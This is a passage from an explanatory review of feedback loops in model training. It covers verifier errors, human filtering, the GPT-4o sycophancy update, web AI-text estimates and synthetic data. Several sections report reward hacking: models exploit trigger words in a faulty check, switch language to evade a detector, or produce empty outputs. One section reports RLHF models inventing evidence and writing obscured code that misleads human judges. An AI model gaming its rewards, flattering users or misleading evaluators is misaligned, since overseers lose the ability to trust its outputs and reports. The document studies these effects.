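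Many wrong majority votes also do limited damage. According to figures for TTRL that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward.

Calculating s requires the true answer, so CARE predicts s with two small classifiers, which use signals such as the length of the solutions and how far their answers agree. CARE trains on the votes that look reliable, obtains true answers for the problems where they should matter most, and discards the rest.

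According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, targeted labels prevented collapse but random ones did not. Judging by the table, targeting seems to be only part of the explanation. The two comparison methods that had labels for 20% of the problems also trained on votes for the other 80%, and many of those votes were wrong. For the smallest model, even choosing which problems to label with knowledge of all the answers worked no better than choosing at random, so CARE's advantage there probably came from how it handled the unlabelled problems. Wang and colleagues also found that the comparison methods improved when trained on the labelled problems alone.

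### What checkers get wrong

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. The table gives some of the rates they collected.

| Check | Typical error | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers | Rejecting right answers | Rejected 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science |
| Tests for programs | Accepting wrong programs | Known-wrong fixes could pass on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems |
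| Language models as judges | Accepting wrong or empty answers | One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems |
| Lean proofs | Proving the wrong statement | An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven |

Rules for comparing answers often fail on notation, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Two developers who both reward "correct answers" may therefore be training on quite different rewards.

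Audits can also be wrong. The original tests for one set of Python exercises accepted 15.3% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong.

Model judges can fail in much cruder ways, and some approve a response that contains only a punctuation mark. Llama-3-70B approved replies with no real content 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. In one experiment that used a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the reward, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed. The models mostly ended up producing empty outputs, usually within about 170 steps.

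It is far harder to get an invalid proof past Lean, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, Lean will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion about that number. Translation is probably the main reason the Lean check in *JURY-RL* was imperfect. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. But it rejected 12% of the right answers, while the judge rejected about 4%.

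Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, whereas a model's outputs change during training. One study tested a judge that had no reference answers and found that the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. The study didn't train a model against the judge, but it suggests that a check can become less reliable as a model improves and its mistakes become subtler.

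### Errors that slow training and errors that ruin it

Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Random errors mostly cancel out, but tolerance varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

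Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a check's errors follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact check, and introduced one kind of error into the check at a time. The models initially got about 20% of answers right. With the exact check, accuracy reached 85.6% in the comparison that Gupta and Joshi report.

| Error added to the check | Effect on training |
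|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | Slower, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving, at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses, to 0.6% |

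Wrongful rejections did little lasting damage because the models could learn to avoid them. When the check rejected right answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Right answers then earned rewards again. Models can't adapt this way if a check rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, because they then have no rewarded answers to learn from.

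Wrongful acceptances are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check. When the check accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, so learning stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

The two trigger words had different effects because each was associated with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly opened with that word and then did the arithmetic properly. One rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. To measure the difference, the researchers define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

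C(t) = average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain t,

where A* is the relative score that an exact check would give. Suppose 20% of all outputs are right. A right output then scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the outputs with a trigger are right, C is 0.25, and if only 5% are, it is −0.375. A common trigger with a negative C tends to cause collapse, while one with a positive C tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C usually fade, because the correct rewards work against them before they can spread.

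A check with a lower error rate can lead to worse training results. In one test, the check accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but both models, especially OLMo, did worse than when the check accepted errors in both directions. The one-sided error probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate. Youden's index, measured before training, would have wrongly ranked the one-sided check higher.

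Using the exact check every tenth step made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty check then accepted every output and had no further influence, so all the useful learning came from the steps with the exact check.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but real checks differ in a similar way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the models didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the programming tests, and the gaps inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on new problems. By contrast, the judge that accepted empty outputs had a weakness that a model could easily find and exploit on every question.

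### Whether checked training adds ability

Yue and colleagues found that original models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts, which suggests that training with outside checks may only make a model more reliable. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes both this view and the opposing one, that sufficiently long training can lead to strategies the original model lacked.

The best-known evidence for the opposing view is ProRL, which Nvidia researchers published in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty so that changes could accumulate. On some tasks, the original model failed however many attempts the researchers allowed, while the trained model succeeded. On some mathematics tests, however, they saw little or no gain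 when the models were given many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had.

More recent work supports parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 primary-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but right after training. The original model solved each one within 64 attempts. Most of the improvement from training came from better formatting, although longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. These problems are a weak test of new ability, though, because the original model solved them in 23.5% of single attempts.

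Pass@k can also overstate the original model's ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain their whole result. But the possibility of guessing makes scores at very large k harder to interpret on tests that check only the final answer.

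*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but argues that training can't extend a model's abilities. It points out that training leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged and only selects among tokens that were already plausible under the original model.

Training can help a model solve a problem it previously failed in 256 attempts, even if the original model could already make every decision the solution requires. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and the original model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", also attributes the change to a small number of decisions.

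In self-training, a model can't learn directly from a problem it never solves, but it can learn the decisions that problem requires from easier problems that need only a few of them. If a solution takes 20 decisions, raising the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 60% would make the full solution about 38 times more likely. This may partly explain why results depend so much on the mix of problems and the length of training.

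Models don't always lose rare solutions during training. When given several attempts per mathematics problem, models trained with the Lean check and fallback reward scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than those trained on true answers. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fallback, which keeps alternative answers in use. They tested at most 16 attempts per problem, so the advantage may not hold with hundreds.

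The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. Training with outside checks clearly makes some solutions common that were previously too rare to be useful. There is less evidence that it produces methods with no recognisable basis in the original model, and pass@k alone can't show whether it does.

### Work without a cheap check

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is usually much easier than producing it. It also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

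Many other kinds of work have no comparable check. A program can count the words in a legal argument and confirm that the cases it cites exist, but it can't determine whether the argument would persuade a court. The outcome of a medical treatment or a business plan may take years to observe, and it depends on more than the advice. He and colleagues add that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models approach or exceed human expertise in a field.

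Developers can check answers automatically in more subjects by changing the format of the task. One project that He and colleagues describe turned web questions about law, physics and social science into multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade. These test whether a model can recognise a right answer, but they leave out much of what a lawyer or scientist does. Training on them may therefore improve only the part of the work that a program can check.

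Another approach has a language model judge open-ended answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training experiment in which 39% of the criteria newly credited by a weak judge were credited wrongly early on, rising to 65% during training. This error rate did not rise with a stronger judge. Even so, judges that compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge on 78.4% of prompts, so a more accurate judge did not make up for what the rubric had missed.

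## Experiments and incidents in which people do the filtering

When no program can judge a model's outputs, developers often let people choose among them. People can provide an outside check, for example when they notice that a model's advice didn't work. But their choices may reflect only how appealing an output is, or how popular it already was when they saw it. Which of these happens depends on what people can perceive and whether they see each other's choices.

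### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered free songs by 48 little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of them under 25. Participants chose a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars as it played, and could then download it.

A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. All download counts started at zero, and each person saw only the counts from their own world, so the popularity of the same songs developed separately in each world.

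A song's share of downloads in the independent group measured its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when nobody knows what others chose.

In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the social worlds saw them ranked by downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent group, and the inequality was greater in the second.

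Success also became harder to predict. For each song, the researchers calculated the average difference in download share between pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, since the first experiment produced only about 17 downloads per song in each world. To estimate how much, they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world, and compared the halves. The social worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, especially in the second experiment. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

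Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each. Women made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same website, although they doubt that this had much effect. Ranking the songs also put the popular ones where people would see them first, so some participants may have responded to a song's position rather than its popularity.

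### How early luck compounds

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data by separating the choice of which song to try from the choice of whether to download it after listening. They found that social influence mattered only for the first choice. An early download therefore makes the next person more likely to try the song, which gives it another chance of being downloaded. The share of listeners who then download it depends on the song's own appeal.

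In a simple model of this process, called Pólya's urn, people choose between two songs in proportion to their download counts, and each song starts with one download. If the songs are equally appealing, then once they have 100 downloads in total, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. The first few downloads have the most influence, because one more download changes the proportions much more when there are only two or three.

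If half of the people who try song A download it, but only 40% of those who try song B do, B's count typically grows about 250-fold in the time A's grows 1,000-fold. A should eventually lead from any starting point, but if B starts with ten times as many downloads, A's count has to grow about 100,000-fold to catch up. Real listeners follow the counts less strictly than in this example, so a good song can recover faster.

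The theorem on retraining models on the outputs people pick assumes a fixed preference, so the result is the same every time. If people see each other's picks, the result can also depend on who chose first.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity could become real. In another music market, with 12,207 participants, they inverted the displayed popularity so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. This fits the two-step explanation, since the false counts could lead people to try worse songs but couldn't make them like what they heard.

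People may also correct some false signals more readily than others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned over 100,000 comments on a Reddit-like site to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. A false upvote attracted more upvotes, while a false downvote attracted both more downvotes and enough upvotes to cancel them out.

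### What survives retelling

Unlike a downloaded song, a story changes as people retell it. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and rewrites it from memory for the next person, as in the telephone game. In the standard version, the only filter is what people remember and choose to include, because nobody decides whether a story is worth passing on.

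In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compared retelling stories with deciding whether to share them. He wrote three short stories, each in a neutral version and a version with one more striking detail, which was negative, threatening or disgusting. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, another 1,200 read the same stories and said whether they would share them online.

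| Added detail | Effect on how much of the story survived retelling | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | More survived | Increased |
| Threatening | More survived | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Decreased when sharing anonymously, otherwise no clear effect |

The stories were invented, so neither version was more accurate, and the preference for negative details can't have been a preference for truth. Each type of detail appeared in only one story, and people said what they would share without actually sharing it, so the results may not hold for real posts. Still, they suggest that people may pass on different material when they click a share button than when they retell a story from memory. Another retelling study, *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, found that retellings can preserve how surprising a story is even when they lose its facts.

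Language models also alter what they retell. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review, notes that many of the preferences found in human chains, such as those for negative and stereotypical content, also appear when models summarise the same stories. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that biases that are negligible in a single output can build up over a chain.

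In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured the loss of facts directly. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, a 195-word news article containing 26 marked details and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, about nine details survived, and most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps. The final texts were about 50 words long. Some shortening was to be expected from the instruction to share the important parts, but nothing in it called for dropping expressions of doubt first.

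The researchers call this loss of doubt "certainty inflation", but their second experiment shows that confidence can also fall. They wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed nearly the same moderate confidence, so a reader could hardly tell how certain the original author had been. The most assertive versions changed more than the most tentative ones.

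People who read the final texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. If readers chose which version to pass on, they might favour the less informative one, although the experiment didn't test this.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

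OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

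OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs data probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreement, but the accounts don't show how much.

Several tests had failed to stop the release:

- Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
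- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that training had just used as a reward. A model that had learned to please users would probably pass. The expert testers knew OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, so they could judge answers by more than whether they liked them.

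OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and more weight for expert testers' impressions. It said it would give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but measuring it would give users time to find out whether the advice was good.

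### Approval without correctness

The GPT-4o incident combined several changes and had no measure of correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers to test the effect of training for approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's judgements, then trains a language model to score well with it.

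In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. After training, 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

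| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passing the two easiest tests of a program | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

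In all three cases, the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the first reward, people ended up judging the answers less accurately than chance.

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which many of the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set, but that model's programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

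People used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

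The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. But the first reward model had learned from people with no time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. Giving people more time may therefore not be enough if a model then learns to exploit flaws in a reward model trained on their judgements.

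The experiment's findings are also limited because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and the programming reward imitated human judgement instead of coming directly from people. But the reward agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other, so the imitation seems reasonable.

### When crowds are accurate

Human judgement also supplied the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task. The dataset's creators had combined the answers of three to five people who had no time limit. People can therefore provide a fairly reliable check under some conditions and a misleading reward under others.

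The classic example of an accurate crowd is a competition at an English livestock fair, which Francis Galton described in *Nature* in 1907. Visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The median of the 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the actual weight was 1,198. Many people guessed too high or too low, but their errors largely cancelled out.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, as with wrong votes during training. If ChatGPT users share a preference for answers that agree with them, collecting more thumbs-up data measures that preference more precisely but doesn't make the ratings a better guide to good advice.

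Majority votes also help only if the evaluators are competent enough. Before the model was trained with the first reward, Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected 59% of its wrong answers. If all wrong answers were equally convincing and 11 evaluators voted independently, the majority would reject about 73%. After training, the evaluators rejected only 35%, and the same vote would reject about 15%. Voting would then increase errors instead of reducing them, even though the evaluators hadn't changed. As with an automatic check, developers have to measure the evaluators' competence on the current model's outputs.

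The third condition is independence. Averaging somewhat correlated judgements can still help, but correlation limits the benefit. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, even an infinite crowd is only as accurate as ten independent people. *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, a blog post about the Music Lab experiment, cites James Surowiecki's overly strict claim in *The Wisdom of Crowds* that a crowd is wise only if its members' judgements are uncorrelated.

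Following others can still be sensible for an individual. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where the other customers may know more. But each person who follows the crowd stops adding information to it.

Suppose people choose one after another between two options, each with a private clue that is right 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same option, the third should choose it too, even against their own clue, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same situation, so their choices reveal nothing new. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The crowd settles on the wrong option about 16% of the time, however many people join. If 101 people each relied on their own clue, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

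Feedback from outcomes can show whether these conditions hold. At the livestock fair, the scales gave the correct answer. In the Music Lab, people could find out whether they liked a song by playing it, which may be why the best songs recovered from false rankings. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a business plan usually does so long before anyone knows whether the business will succeed, so the approval measures only how good the plan looks. Comparing earlier judgements with later results would show which people, and which kinds of output, a developer can rely on.

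## Observations of the web, training datasets and search

Developers who train on web text also train on model output, whether or not they intend to run a filter loop. The amount depends on how much of the web was written by models, which pages developers collect, and which of those pages their filters keep. Anyone can measure the web, but the companies behind the largest models rarely publish their training data.

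### How much of the web models have written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl scans between January 2021 and July 2026. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text that language models train on. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researchers counted pages that scored at least 0.2. These made up 10% of pages in July 2026, and 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

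Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% rests on at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. Pew Research Center reports that the detector agreed with Pangram's commercial model on 96% of 62,370 pages, but even two detectors that each flagged about 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90% of them.

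Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, independently estimated from 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages that 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimate for English-only pages was 32.8%. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

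Unlike Pew, they corrected for the detector's mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is

p = (q − f) / (s − f),

where p is the true share of AI pages, q the share that the detector flags, f the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and s the share of AI pages it catches. The researchers estimated f from crawls before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and s from collections of text known to be AI-generated. On English pages, Open Pangram's f was 4.5% and its s about 72.5%. If it flagged 25% of pages, the corrected share would be 30%. Their full model allows the error rates to vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

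Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages, using the oldest copy of each in the Internet Archive. They found that about 35% of those published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Graphite, which sells advice on search visibility, used a narrower sample in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It counted only dated English articles and classed about half as primarily AI-generated.

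| Study | What it sampled | Latest share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10% (July 2026) |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | 24% (August 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words | 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | New English articles of at least 100 words | 49.9% (early 2026) |

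### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because some cover all pages and others only new ones. Most of the web predates ChatGPT or has changed little since, so the AI-written share is lower among all pages. The estimates also define AI content differently. Ahrefs, another company in the search business, reported in 2025 that 74% of new pages include some AI content, a figure cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-written.

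The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% is harder to explain, since both studies used Open Pangram and their figures describe English pages in the same archive one month apart. Correcting Pew's figure with the formula raises it only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded short pages, which make up about 42% of the archive. Even if those pages contained no AI text, excluding them would raise the corrected figure only to about 22%.

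The rest probably comes from how the two teams used the detector. It flagged 4.5% of early English pages in one study and about 1% in the other, so the first team must have set it to be more sensitive or given it different text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard page elements first, while Pew scored all the text on the page. Pew also chose its cut-off to match Pangram's commercial model.

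Their statistical uncertainty range, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks too narrow. They added a second detector, Binoculars, partly because its errors should be unrelated to Open Pangram's. But its Youden's index on web pages was close to zero, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. In tests on other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text, and the test texts came from 2023 models. However, a newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 early pages, which supports the assumption that Open Pangram's early flags were mistakes.

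All four studies in the table use a Pangram detector, so their findings that AI text is spreading are less independent than they seem. Graphite also ran two detectors from other companies and found similar trends. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed fewer than 2% of AI-generated test articles, but no human had edited those test articles.

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the overall AI share has risen faster over the same period. A steady 50% share of new articles would raise the overall share toward 50%, but more and more slowly. If both studies are right, the acceleration must come from other kinds of pages, edits to old pages, or growth in the number of new pages.

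### Where the text is, and what it is like

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, roughly the share of time a person following links at random would spend on each. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would take in much less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

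Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had changed in ways that people fear. AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. In months with more AI text, pages overall were also more similar to each other and more positive. But AI text may be concentrated in marketing, which is repetitive and positive whoever writes it, and the correlation across 33 months could reflect anything else that changed over the same period.

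The study found no significant decline in factual accuracy or stylistic variety. The accuracy test could easily have missed a modest decline, since 50 people checked claims from only five articles each, or fewer than eight articles a month.

Changes in wording can be measured without an AI detector. Bestvater and colleagues compared web pages from early 2023 with pages from early 2026 and found that em dashes and a set of words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", had each become about twice as frequent. Constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Some of this could come from people imitating what they read. Either way, phrases common in model outputs now make up more of the text available for training future models.

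### Filters between the web and the training set

People already choose among generated images before developers reuse them. JourneyDB, a dataset that Sun, Pan and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 4 million Midjourney images with their prompts. It draws on images that users chose to enlarge, the selection step that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. The developers of PixArt-α, a different image generator, used JourneyDB in training. This shows that developers have trained one model on images people selected from another, but not that the same model goes through repeated rounds of selection and training.

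In 2022, LAION, a nonprofit that publishes image datasets, created LAION-Aesthetics by using a small model instead of a person to select from billions of web images. LAION trained the model to predict how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version partly on pictures that scored above 5. Some of the ratings used to train the predictor were for AI-generated pictures, so people's preferences among model outputs influenced which web images were used to train a later model.

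Text pipelines use quality classifiers in a similar way. To build the public dataset FineWeb-Edu (2024), Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B to grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. It then trained a smaller classifier to predict the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. DCLM, another public dataset from 2024, kept the 10% of documents most similar to a set of good examples, many of them answers written by GPT-4.

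These filters don't check whether a page is true, and they aren't designed to remove AI text. A classifier that selects for clear, explanatory writing may score AI text higher. The Price equation implies that filtering could still help if clear pages are more accurate on average, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the unfiltered text.

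FineWeb's developers also trained small models on individual crawls. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in the latest crawls, but models trained on those crawls did no worse than models trained on earlier ones. But the latest crawls were from early 2024, when about 7% of .com pages contained AI text by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Newer crawls may also be better for unrelated reasons.

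### Text written for training

Developers also add generated text on purpose, usually by having a model rewrite web pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But models trained on one part rewritten text to two parts web text reached the same error on held-out text 5 to 10 times faster when the training set was large. The best share of rewritten text was typically around 30%. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results on many kinds of text when used alone, and mixtures containing it showed some of the decline that theories of model collapse predict.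 Larger models didn't necessarily write better training data than one with about 8 billion parameters.

The difference between rewriting and writing from scratch makes sense, because a rewritten page keeps much of its human author's information, while a textbook written from scratch contains only information the generator already had. The study covered a single round of generation, so it can't show what happens when rewritten pages are rewritten again.

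Rewriting can also help a model learn more from scarce text. In an experiment Moonshot AI reported for its model Kimi K2 in 2025, a model trained ten times on the same passages answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered 28.9%. The facts were the same, so the gain came from the varied wording.

Test scores could also improve because the rewriting model added test questions to the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched rewritten web text for word sequences from benchmarks. It found about 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the source pages. The highest rate for any combination of prompt and model was only 0.057% of documents. This makes copying an unlikely explanation for gains, but a search for matching words would miss questions that the model had paraphrased.

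### Search, recommendation and other models' output

Search engines and recommendation systems can form a feedback loop without retraining a language model. In *Source Echo Chamber* (2024), Zhou, Dai and colleagues simulated recommenders that chose between human-written and AI-generated content. The recommenders tended to favour the AI-generated content, and this bias grew when simulated users' clicks became new training data. The simulation shows how the bias could build up, but real users might respond differently and a company could change its ranking.

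In June 2026, Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reported similar simulations of AI search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages before it answers. Graphite asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best, and gave them real web pages as references. It then turned the answers into articles and used those as references in later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations.

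The research isn't peer-reviewed, and Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject. Its earlier work is also evidence against the scenario. Graphite says that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, and suspects that publishers stopped increasing their output because such articles perform poorly in search. If so, search ranking is filtering out much of the material that the simulations feed back in.

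Convergence is a problem only for some questions. Answers about when a shop closes should all be the same, but the best restaurant is a matter of taste, so a repeated recommendation may only reflect which name came up first. Companies have an incentive to influence which name comes up, and Axios describes some that publish rankings of their own products in the hope that chatbots will cite them.

AI text on the web comes from many different models, but most experiments on collapse train one model on its own output. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found that models trained this way can learn concepts missing from their own training data, but that their performance on shared tasks can also become more alike. Both results are plausible together, because a model can learn new information from another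 model's output but has less left to learn as the models come to know the same things. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse persists when many different models contribute.

### Small-language Wikipedias

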